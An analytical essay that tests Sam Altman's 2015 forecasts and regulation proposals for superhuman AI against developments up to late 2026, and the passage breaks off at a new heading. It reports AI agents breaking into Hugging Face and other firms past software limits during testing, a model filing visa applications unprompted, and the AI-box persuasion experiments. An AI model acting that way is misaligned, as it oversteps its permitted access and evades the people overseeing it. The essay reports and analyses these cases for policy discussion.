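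If growth were starting to outpace an exponential, the doubling time would keep shrinking. But a handful of models is thin evidence, and task length had already risen eightfold in the few months between the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. One participant in a forum discussion, *Interpreting the METR time horizons post*, treated an earlier shift from seven-month to four-month doublings as similarly weak evidence, to be weighed against prior beliefs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the measurements are also becoming less reliable.

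### The brain in graphics chips

Altman suggested a calculation in a footnote for readers who wanted to guess a date, but didn't do it himself. Readers were to assume that a human brain has 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and that the average neuron fires five times a second. They could then work out when a computer would have the memory and speed to simulate such a brain.

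If every firing sends a signal through each of the neuron's synapses, the brain handles 100 trillion synapses × 5 firings a second = 500 trillion signals a second. Altman gave no figure for memory per synapse. Storing each synapse's strength as a 32-bit number takes four bytes, or 400 terabytes for the whole brain.

A leading graphics chip of early 2015, Nvidia's GeForce GTX Titan X, could do about 6.6 trillion 32-bit calculations a second and had 12 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's Rubin chip of 2026 does 130 trillion and has 288 gigabytes, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. At one calculation per signal, a brain would need this many chips:

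| | Brain, on Altman's figures | Titan X chips (2015) | Rubin chips (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second | 500 trillion | about 76 | about 4 |
| Memory | 400 terabytes | about 33,000 | about 1,400 |

Memory limits the number of brains in both years. A data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips, for which NVIDIA publishes specifications, has 12 petabytes of memory, enough for 30 such brains. Its processors, using less precise 16-bit numbers, could handle the signals of about 320,000 brains.

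This sum does not work well for predicting a date, because computers had already met its requirements when Altman proposed it. Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, the fastest supercomputer of the time, had more than 1,000 terabytes of memory and could do about 34 quadrillion calculations a second, nearly 70 times what the sum requires. One calculation per signal may be far too few, because real synapses are complicated. If the true figure were a thousand, Tianhe-2 would have fallen well short, but the 2026 data centre would still be more than fast enough. Uncertainty about the hardware alone therefore moves the date by many years.

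A brain also has to learn. Running at 500 trillion signals a second for 20 years makes about 3 × 10^23 signals, and OpenAI used about that many calculations to train GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs, but it was nothing like a 20-year-old. Altman had given a reason to distrust this kind of estimate in his first essay, where he noted that human and chimp brains look much alike yet differ wildly in what they can do. If so, we can't use a synapse count to predict when a machine will think like a person, only roughly when hardware will no longer be the obstacle. The rest depends on algorithms, which Altman named as the other half of the forecast, and nobody has a growth curve that predicts when new ones will be invented.

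### What the algorithms lacked

Altman was more perceptive about algorithms. Neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, had done better than he expected. He thought unsupervised learning was "a weaker point" and probably critical.

In supervised learning, people label the examples, for instance by marking which photographs show cats and which show dogs. Labels are expensive, and children learn most things without them. Unsupervised learning means finding structure in data that nobody has labelled. The version that succeeded, which researchers usually call self-supervised learning, gets its labels from the data. A language model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually comes next, and adjusts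 the network to reduce it. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is 1 if that probability was 1/2 and 10 if it was 1/1,024. Over billions of repetitions, the model has to pick up grammar, facts and some reasoning, because all of them help it predict the next word.

OpenAI trained its first GPT model this way in 2018, on several thousand unpublished books, and then needed only modest amounts of labelled data to adapt it to particular tasks. ChatGPT and its competitors are built on this method. Altman had identified the most important gap, and the researchers who told him they were optimistic about closing it were right.

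It was far from obvious at the time. Andrew Ng had built AI at Google and taught it at Stanford before becoming chief scientist of Baidu. Some time after the essays, he wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that almost all the economic value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, and he gave this as a sign of how limited AI was. This accurately described the products then on sale, but it turned out to be a bad guide to the next few years.

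Altman's bolder idea, which he attributed to "many respected neocortex researchers", was that a single algorithm might underlie all intelligence. The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which neuroscientists rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound, and that part learned to respond to images. This suggests that one learning procedure can handle different senses, but it doesn't show what the procedure is or that planning and language use it too.

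Part of this reasoning has held up. Since Google researchers introduced a network design called the transformer in 2017, developers have used it for text, pictures, sound and computer code, with few changes. That is close to Altman's suggestion that intelligence could emerge from "a small number of algorithms operating with a lot of compute power". He also wrote that we could be "one algorithm away", though he added that we might equally be "completely off track". The "one algorithm" remark has held up less well. Developers now train a model to predict text, then train it on people's judgments of its answers, then reward it for solving problems with checkable solutions, and each stage took years of separate work. No one has shown that the brain learns as transformers do.

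He also complained that people redefine intelligence whenever a program gets good at something, citing chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and self-driving cars. The self-driving example was premature, since in 2015 the cars were still experiments with a human ready to take over. People do redefine intelligence in this way, and it makes progress look slower than it is, but sometimes the revised opinion is correct. Chess did turn out to need less general intelligence than people had supposed, and Altman said that brute search had worked better than expected. His complaint removes one bad reason for thinking that SMI is far off, but it isn't evidence that SMI is near.

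### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng argued the opposite in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Robohub linked to on 27 February 2015, two days after Altman's first essay. He was responding to Musk and Hawking, not to Altman. Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In hundreds of years, overpopulation might be killing settlers there, but nobody could do anything productive about it today. He said dangerous AI might likewise be hundreds or even thousands of years away.

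The interviewer asked whether continued progress might change things within 40 years. Ng replied that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He said translation programs had read practically every text that existed in both English and Chinese, yet still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He concluded that the human learning algorithm must be very different.

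Ng's argument was better than anything Altman offered about timing, because it began from a measured difference between people and machines. Language models still need vastly more text than a child does, as Ng observed, but the inference that AI must therefore be a long way from human performance was wrong. Developers made translation good by using far more computing power and data, much of it text in a single language, without first discovering how people learn from so much less.

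On LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about superintelligence, the thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* discussed the interview in March 2015 ("UFAI" is short for "unfriendly AI"). One commenter gave what is still the main reply. Muehlhauser's institute held that uncertainty about timing "means we should not be confident we have all the time we need", which differs from claiming that AI will arrive soon. If making a machine safe takes 20 years of research and there is a 10% chance of SMI within 20 years, then waiting for clear signs means a 10% chance of starting too late. Someone who thinks the probability of arrival this century is one in a million can ignore that risk, but Ng, who said "I don't know" about the number of centuries, hadn't given grounds for such confidence.

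The Mars comparison also relies on the problem growing visibly. Settlers would see their cities fill up over generations and have time to respond. Altman worried that self-improving machines might not leave people that time.

Another commenter defended Ng more narrowly, saying it was fair not to know how to work on the problem productively "even after looking into the issue". According to the thread, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, thought that human-level AI was not near but would raise important issues when it came, and that people should discuss these without acting yet. But productive work was closer than they supposed, and took two years to find rather than centuries. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, who had worked in Ng's laboratory at Baidu, published a list of concrete safety problems with colleagues at Google and elsewhere. A year later researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind,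 including Amodei, taught programs to pursue goals that people had conveyed only by comparing pairs of short video clips. OpenAI later used a descendant of that method to train ChatGPT. Ng could answer that this work succeeded because it dealt with systems that existed, and it hasn't shown how to control SMI.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Altman called recursive self-improvement "a powerful force" when nobody had an example of it to measure. The closest anyone has come to measuring it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

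The published part of the case depends on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

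METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

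People still direct AI development. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's view that AI cannot yet make major advances by itself in the most important stages of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could come soon. Altman had written of software that improves itself, but METR measured something closer to a research staff that works much faster because of its tools.

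In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) separately calculates how much faster methods must advance for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through both more computing power and better methods. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and computing power still does, better methods must now contribute three to raise the total from two units to four. Depending on the starting shares, methods have to advance perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

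Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, in the sense that

speed of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

then with the same computers, going 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra rounds this up to about 10, because discoveries become harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12. The agreement is encouraging but not strong support, since people are poor judges of their own productivity and the square root is an assumption. If labour counted for two-thirds and computers for one-third, the range would be about 3 to 5 before rounding up.

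A rate that has doubled once fits both columns of the table above. It could be a single step up to a steeper exponential, or the early part of a curve on which the rate keeps doubling. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more doubtful, and breaks the feedback loop into three links:

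- Better AI has to supply more research labour. Davidson finds this link much stronger than he had thought, since a moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in labour.
- More labour has to speed up research even though the supply of computers for experiments hasn't grown any faster. Progress has doubled without hitting that limit, which refutes the most pessimistic economists, but the limit could still bite later. Some methods may also work only at scales of training that nobody can yet afford.
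- More research has to keep producing better AI as discoveries become harder. Here the new evidence is slight.

Davidson concludes that whether automating AI research would lead to runaway progress "could go either way". Even without a runaway, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster. His doubts are about the condition that Altman's double exponential requires, and a single doubling isn't enough to show that this condition holds.

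Altman's alternative, that people might barely notice, has so far been closer to the truth for those outside the companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that anyone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic published a risk report in August, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

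More than eleven years have gone by without SMI, so the low end of Altman's range has passed. If Cotra's naive extrapolation proved right, Altman's "decades" would be too long, and he would have been wise not to rule out something close to ten years. If computing power becomes the limit, "decades" may still be right.

### Who would build it

Altman also guessed who would develop superhuman machine intelligence first. He thought a "lone wolf in a garage" could do it, but that a group of very smart people with a lot of resources was more likely, probably with US companies involved. So far he has been right. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies, though much of Google's work happens at DeepMind in London, and training costs too much for someone working alone. Altman helped to make the forecast come true, so its success is weaker evidence of foresight than if a bystander had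 made it.

His prediction about governments has held up less well. He expected them to "out-resource any private company" once they became serious about SMI. Either they have not become serious or he was wrong about what they would spend. Chan and Huamani observe that most of what the public knows about the leading systems and their risks still comes from the companies that make them. METR could examine Anthropic's data only because Anthropic invited it to.

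## The second essay: what Altman wanted governments to do

In his second essay, Altman proposed rules that would have made inspections like METR's compulsory. He said he usually thought governments regulated technology too much, but he made an exception where humanity's survival was in question.

Altman had two dangers in mind. In the misuse case, people deliberately use machine intelligence to do harm, for example by wrecking financial markets or air traffic control. In the accident case, a machine acts in ways its makers did not intend. He listed five things that regulation should do about them:

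1. Observe progress. Regulators would look around the world for groups that seemed to be training a significant machine intelligence, or to be getting help from one. Companies working on SMI would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to disclose how.
2. Require safeguards during development. Beyond "a certain checkpoint", developers might have to work only on computers with no network connection, get human approval for each round of self-improvement and let outsiders review parts of the code.
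3. Set operating rules for the first SMI. It must do no direct or indirect harm to humanity. It should detect any other SMI under development but take no action against it, and should otherwise have no effect on the world.
4. Fund research by groups that comply, especially research on safety.
5. Provide a long-term framework for living alongside SMI. The most optimistic version he could think of was some kind of merger between humans and machines.

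Most of these proposals concern accidents. Altman expected the first serious dangers to come from people and machines working together, yet he proposed no rule about who could use a powerful machine or for what. The operating rules would prevent misuse of the first SMI, but only by making it useless for almost everything.

### An agency that companies could trust

Altman wanted a new agency because the US government had "broken all trust with the tech community" over the previous couple of years. He did not say how. Dataconomy took him to mean the conduct of the intelligence services and of the government in general, which is very likely right. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, had begun leaking documents about its surveillance. They showed, among other things, that the agency had tapped the links between Google's data centres, and engineers who learned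 this were unlikely to welcome government officials into their laboratories.

A new agency would have solved only part of that problem. Its staff would have had no role in the surveillance, but other agencies in the same government could have asked for whatever the staff learned, and Altman proposed no limit on such sharing. Letting companies keep their methods to themselves would have helped, since the agency would have had less to pass on.

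The United States has not created this agency. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes a White House proposal that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies. It had not become law when AGORA collected it in July. The administration instead has a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term the administration now uses for all AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton oversees the agencies whose surveillance caused much of the damage to trust. The closest equivalent to Altman's agency is the AI Office, which the European Commission set up in Brussels in 2024.

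### The SILEX precedent

Altman wrote that governments had classified privately developed knowledge before when it carried "mass risk to human life", and that SILEX was perhaps the best-known example.

SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation) is a way of enriching uranium with lasers. FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* credits it to Australian scientists working in 1992. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, if enriched far enough, a bomb. An American company, USEC, acquired the process, and in June 2001 the US Department of Energy classified parts of it. This was unusual, according to Secrecy News' *DOE CLASSIFIES PRIVATELY HELD INFO* (2001), because the government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act makes an exception for nuclear weapons and related subjects, where all information counts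 as restricted until officials declassify it, whoever thought of it, so in principle the government could seize a private citizen's sketch of a bomb.

Other private research besides SILEX has been classified. Secrecy News corrected its claim that SILEX was unique after a former head of classification at the department recalled that some laser fusion work by the private company KMS Fusion in the early 1970s had also counted as classified. The serving head knew of at least one more case. In 1972 officials told anyone working on isotope separation to notify them once a process worked, so that the officials could give guidance on secrecy. That notice is a better precedent for Altman's proposal than SILEX because it required private researchers to report a dangerous capability once they had developed it.

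Altman's example shows that the US government can restrict dangerous private research, but it is hard to apply to AI. The power comes from a law about nuclear technology, and a risk to many lives is not enough to invoke it. Secrecy News names only one other law that lets the government impose secrecy on private information, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which applies to patent applications. Congress would have to pass a new law for AI. The limits of the power also remained untested after SILEX, because the owners did not contest the decision and no court had ruled on whether such laws are constitutional. When the government sued in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, it won a preliminary injunction, but others published the information before the appeal was decided.

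Classification also serves a different purpose from the one Altman had in mind. It helps prevent misuse by keeping knowledge from spreading, but it doesn't make accidents less likely. And officials can't classify methods that companies don't have to show them.

### The rules in force in December 2026

Three sets of rules now address some of the same issues. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that supplies a general-purpose model in Europe. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to developers of the largest models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page pledge that six companies signed with President Trump.

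| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law | Voluntary pledge |
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers whose models took more than 10^25 calculations to train | Developers whose models took more than 10^26, if they earn over $500 million a year | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX |
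| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Auditors the companies hire, and committees of their boards |
| Largest fine | 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | None |

Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

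### Observing progress

Governments have gone furthest with the part of the proposal that is easiest to carry out, requiring companies to show officials what they have. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has crossed or will cross the European threshold. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can then appoint independent experts to evaluate the model and can demand access to it, including its source code. Altman would not have required companies to share their source code. California requires large developers to send the state a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

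None of these arrangements is quite the periodic demonstration that Altman described. The AI Office looks more closely when it has a reason to, and California receives the companies' own summaries instead of seeing the models. How often regulators look matters because the length of the programming tasks that AI models can complete has recently doubled every three to four months. At that rate it grows 8 to 16 times in a year, so what a regulator saw at one annual demonstration would be badly out of date before the next.

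In October 2026 the federal government's Super Intelligence Force told companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their products. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), it did so because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The task force is building a system for early warnings of breaches, hacks and other problems. Its leaders said they would not tolerate late notification, but no new laws or rules were discussed at its first official meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

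Finding projects that nobody has declared is much harder, and none of the three sets of rules provides for it. Altman suggested looking for groups that seemed to be getting help from a machine. A company whose trading or research suddenly went implausibly well might be one, but it might also just be lucky or talented. Hardware is a better clue, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and enough electricity for a town. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report very large training runs, and anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The order relied on people declaring what they owned and applied only to the United States, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. A trained model also needs far less equipment to run than to train, so a stolen copy would be harder to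 find than the project that produced it.

### What would count as a checkpoint?

Altman didn't say what his "certain checkpoint" would be. European and Californian lawmakers chose the number of calculations used in training, which developers can estimate beforehand:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and the tokens are the words and word fragments in the text it is trained on. For each token, each parameter is used in about two calculations when the model makes its prediction and four more when the training program works out the correction. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, well over the European threshold but under California's.

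This makes a convenient checkpoint because a developer knows about it before the machine exists, but it becomes less reliable as methods improve. If developers needed a third as many calculations each year to reach the same ability, a model that took 10^26 calculations would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later. It would be just as dangerous but fall below both thresholds. Officials would have to keep lowering the thresholds, which would catch more and more harmless models.

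The alternative is to test what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network. This measures the danger much more directly, but someone has to build the model first. Tests of ability therefore suit rules about releasing a model, while a threshold based on calculations is better for rules about training one, such as isolating the computers. Altman's safeguards concern development, so he would probably have needed the calculation threshold, though it is cruder, at least at first.

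### Isolation, approval and review

A computer with no network connection is "airgapped". Altman's argument for airgapping looks stronger since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The limits meant to keep them offline were in software, whereas an air gap would have left them no connection to use. But an air gap is a heavy burden on a company that trains its models in enormous data centres and improves them with what it learns from customers online, and the air gap ends when the company sells the product.

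Altman doubted that his safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, because humans would "always be the weak link". He referred to the "AI-in-a-box" experiments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Muehlhauser's institute. In 2002 Yudkowsky played an AI shut in a box and tried, using only typed messages, to persuade another person to let it out. The other person had agreed beforehand to keep it in. Yudkowsky won the first two games and, by his account, one of three later ones for larger stakes. This is thin evidence, since there were only five games, the players were volunteers and he never published the conversations. It does show that an air gap fails if the person guarding it can be persuaded to let the AI out, and a superhuman machine would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

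What it would mean to require human approval for each iteration of self-improving software depends on what counts as an iteration. Training a neural network repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody could approve each adjustment. If an iteration means a new model, there are only a few a year, and company managers already approve them. The difficult cases lie in between, where AI agents propose changes to the programs and experiments that will produce the next model. If agents proposed a thousand changes a day and each took 15 minutes to check properly, a company would need more than 30 full-time reviewers. A company in a race would be tempted to check less carefully, until approval became a formality.

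Altman's third safeguard, outside review of the code, suits ordinary software better than the AI systems that companies build now. A reviewer could read the whole program that trains a network and still have little idea what the trained network would do, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no person wrote. The modern equivalent is to let outsiders test the model itself. SB 53 requires large developers to say how they use outside assessors but does not require them to use any. The signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

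So outside review exists in a weaker form. Neither law requires airgapped development or human approval of each step of self-improvement, and the accord's published commitments do not mention either measure.

The European rules also have a gap at the stage that worried Altman most, because the Act exempts much research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Commission can ask a company to reduce a serious risk and can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but these are mainly powers over products. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission may soon open formal investigations into the two companies, whose agents hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Those agents were being tested, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about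 whether the Act covers such cases. If it doesn't, the strictest AI law in force doesn't apply to one of the clearest examples so far of Altman's accident case.

### Rules for the first SMI

Altman described his ban on harming humanity as the zeroth law from Isaac Asimov's novels. That law also forbids a robot to let humanity come to harm through inaction. Altman had to leave this part out, because a machine could hardly be required both to prevent all harm and to have no effect on the world.

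What remains is still more than anyone knows how to program. Suppose that a programmer tried to write it down:

harm done by an action = how well humanity fares if the machine does nothing − how well it fares if the machine acts

The programmer would need a measure of how well humanity fares, which people have never agreed on. The programmer would also have to decide whether a gain for billions can make up for the death of one person, since Altman's rule refers to "humanity" and not to individuals. Because the rule covers indirect harm, the machine would have to forecast the consequences of its actions indefinitely far into the future. For example, a cheaper way to make fertiliser might feed a continent but also supply bomb-makers. Almost any action has some tiny chance of ending badly, so a machine that could accept no risk could do almost nothing, and somebody would have to decide how much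 risk to allow.

Asimov saw the difficulty. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robot Giskard allows a plot to slowly make the Earth radioactive, because he believes that driving people out to the stars will benefit humanity in the long run. He can't be certain of this, and the uncertainty destroys him.

The other two rules conflict with each other. A machine that watches for rival projects has to use electricity and gather data, which has some effect on the world. Altman allowed for this by exempting whatever detection required. But a machine can always detect a little better with more sensors, more computers and access to more networks. Like Bostrom's agent that never stops checking its 32 paperclips, it could use the exemption to justify taking over every computer in the world to be sure that none held another SMI.

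It is also unclear whether the machine may report what it finds. Detection is useless to people if the machine stays silent, but if it reports that a rival country is a month away from SMI, that country's enemies might bomb the data centre. That would have a very large effect on the world and arguably count as an indirect harm.

Researchers have since made some progress on limiting a machine's effects. In 2020 Alexander Turner and colleagues published a method that takes points away from a program for changing what it could achieve:

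score = reward for the task − λ × change in how well the program could pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing

Here λ is a number that sets how much side effects count. In one small computer game, the program had to get past a box to reach its target. The quickest route pushed the box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. With the penalty, the program took a longer route that left the box movable. But someone has to choose λ. If it is too low, a big enough reward outweighs any side effect, and if it is too high, the program does nothing. A puzzle game is also very different from a machine that understands the world better than its makers do.

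Even a perfect version of Altman's rules would have protected people only for a while. They apply to "the first SMI developed", which may not interfere with the second. Unless they also applied to every later machine, the next developer could build one without them. The first developer would also have spent a fortune on a system it could not sell or use, so every company would have a reason to deny that its machine is an SMI.

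No government has adopted any of these operating rules. Altman wrote that nobody knew how to implement them, and he called for research to start at once. A powerful machine that does one job and leaves everything else alone was a sensible research aim, but a legal requirement has to be something a company can meet and an inspector can check.

### Money as a reward and a penalty

Altman expected investors to help enforce the law by refusing to fund illegal work. Most start-ups and large companies would then comply without much need for police or inspectors.

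This could work well against an ordinary start-up, which soon runs out of cash if investors stay away. It would do less about a government laboratory, or a foreign company whose investors face no such law. It also requires rules that an investor's lawyer can check. A lawyer can easily establish whether a company has filed a report or holds a licence (Altman later argued for licensing), but could not certify that a machine will do no indirect harm to humanity.

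Above all, investors who avoid breaking the law will still fund dangerous work that is legal. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its leaked share prospectus, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in the same week that its agents' break-ins helped bring about the accord. California's largest fine for one violation is one thirty-thousandth of that sum. The maximum European fine, a percentage of worldwide sales, is much more likely to worry an investor.

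The same sums have made Altman's plan to reward good behaviour outdated. In 2015 a public grant could have made a real difference to a small research group. Today it would be a tiny part of a leading company's budget, though it can still matter a lot to universities and charities. Governments do pay for safety research. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025, and SB 53 provides for planning a public computing cluster. Altman proposed making research money depend on following a set of rules for developing SMI, but the two laws and the accord don't do this.

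### Living with SMI

The fifth item was the vaguest, and Altman wrote that "we don't have to figure this out today". Besides the merger, he mentioned that SMI might help people to upload their minds and live for ever in computers, or that we might make it "a descendent of humanity". In the last case there may be no humans left, which is hard to reconcile with an essay about saving them, unless Altman wanted to preserve something broader than the species.

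He had a reason to put the question off, since people cannot plan sensibly for a machine they know so little about. But the choice of rules for the first SMI depends on what people want to happen afterwards. For example, a machine that has no effect on the world would suit people who want time to think, but it would not help those who want to merge with it. No government has adopted such a framework, and the three sets of rules in force are not meant to provide one.

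### Who would be slowed down

Altman wrote that in an ideal world, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the ...". He gave no explicit test for telling them apart, but his fourth item implies that the good guys are those who comply, since they would get money. Complying with the safeguards also takes time, so the grants would have to more than make up for the delay, while people who ignored the rules would lose only the grants.

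Readers raised this objection, among others, in 2015. One commenter in an online discussion argued that regulation would give an advantage to people willing to skirt the rules, and thought AI researchers should design their own regulatory structures and get the government to give them power. The White House accord is close to that suggestion, except that the companies designed the controls with officials and the controls have no legal force. Altman gave no single answer to the objection, but he thought the first SMI would probably come from a well-funded group, which investors and regulators could influence, and he wanted someone to search for the others. This answer depends on how well the search works, and governments have done less about the search than about any other part of his first item.

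Altman dealt more directly with the worry that regulation would let another country take the lead. He did not think "a little bit of regulation" would overcome US companies' head start and density of talent. Whether that is right depends on how far ahead the companies are and how long the rules would delay them. A six-month delay would leave companies with a two-year lead still ahead, but it would put companies with a three-month lead behind. Altman gave no figure for either the lead or the delay, and the safeguards he listed, if taken seriously, are more than a little regulation. Airgapped development alone could delay a company by much more than a few months.

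After Musk asked US governors for AI regulation in 2017, Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence* argued that governments should instead help speed AI up, both for national security and because this was the best hope of stopping a malevolent AI. This matches the half of Altman's sentence about speeding up the good guys. The argument relies on the faster side being able to control what it builds, and Altman had said that nobody yet knew how to do that.

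His appeal to "all other governments" makes it even harder to decide who the bad guys are, because Chinese and American officials would be unlikely to agree. Each government would also be tempted to slow down foreign companies and help its own. Altman proposed similar rules everywhere, but no treaty or cross-border inspectors. He compared SMI to aliens and hoped that its difference from humans would make ordinary political quarrels look small enough for people to agree quickly.

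Altman expected critics to say that his proposals were not nearly specific enough, and he agreed. VentureBeat noticed that he had set no date for any of them. He meant the essay to start a conversation, which is a fair defence of the first two items, because officials could fill in the details, and some have. Within weeks Altman was working with Musk on a letter to the US government about regulation. The third item is quite specific, but nobody can carry it out.

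The psychiatrist Scott Alexander questioned the idea of good and bad guys in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He was responding to an interview about OpenAI that December, in which Altman and Musk discussed what would happen if a "Dr. Evil" got hold of a superhuman machine. Alexander complained that they talked about who would "use" it "as if it were a microwave or something". This criticism applies less to the second essay than to the interview, because Altman had included the possibility of an accident in the essay. But if nobody can control the machine, it matters much less who owns it, and slowing down only the bad guys doesn't prevent the good guys from causing an accident.

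## Jaan Tallinn's public case for taking AI risk seriously

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, had been warning audiences about AI for several years before Altman's essays. Like Altman, he had made his name in technology and had done no research in AI. In 2015 he wanted more safety research and more responsible developers, and he was wary of politics. By December 2026 he wanted companies, including one he partly owned, to stop training new models.

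Tallinn was a founding engineer of the file-sharing program Kazaa and the internet calling service Skype. He sold his Skype shares when eBay bought the company in September 2005. He later invested in DeepMind and sat on its board. He also co-founded two organisations that work on threats to humanity's survival, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts in 2014.

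### From Skype to Yudkowsky

Tallinn came across Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings in 2007 or 2008 and met him in March 2009 in a café beside a Californian highway, where they talked for four hours. Tallinn recalled in a 2015 talk that he came away thinking Yudkowsky had a strong argument that AI would not turn out well by default, even though Yudkowsky's institute belonged to neither industry nor academia. Tallinn told Edge, a website that publishes conversations with scientists, that a lawsuit over Skype was keeping him from his daily work there at the time and he was looking for something else important to do.

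Tallinn credited his programming career with making him take Yudkowsky seriously. A computer can perform a billion logical steps and still give the output that the input and the steps imply. So he thought that if an argument is precise enough to turn into code, at least in principle, people should judge it without regard to who makes it. This is a good rule for checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not for checking whether the premises are true. Much of the dispute over Altman's first essay is about premises, such as whether training leaves a machine with scruples.

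Tallinn is also a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, and he looked for a problem on which one more person would make a large difference. He didn't think he could do much about inequality or global warming. In December 2012 he said in Marketplace's *Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on surviving the rise of the machines* that humanity spent more on lipstick research than on making sure it survived the century. He thought the danger was large as well as neglected. The philosopher Huw Price, who shared a taxi with him in Copenhagen in 2011, wrote that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer.

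Altman came to the subject later than Tallinn, probably through Bostrom's book, but both had consulted people at Yudkowsky's institute. In Altman's case, Muehlhauser, who worked there, had read his drafts.

### Where Tallinn spoke

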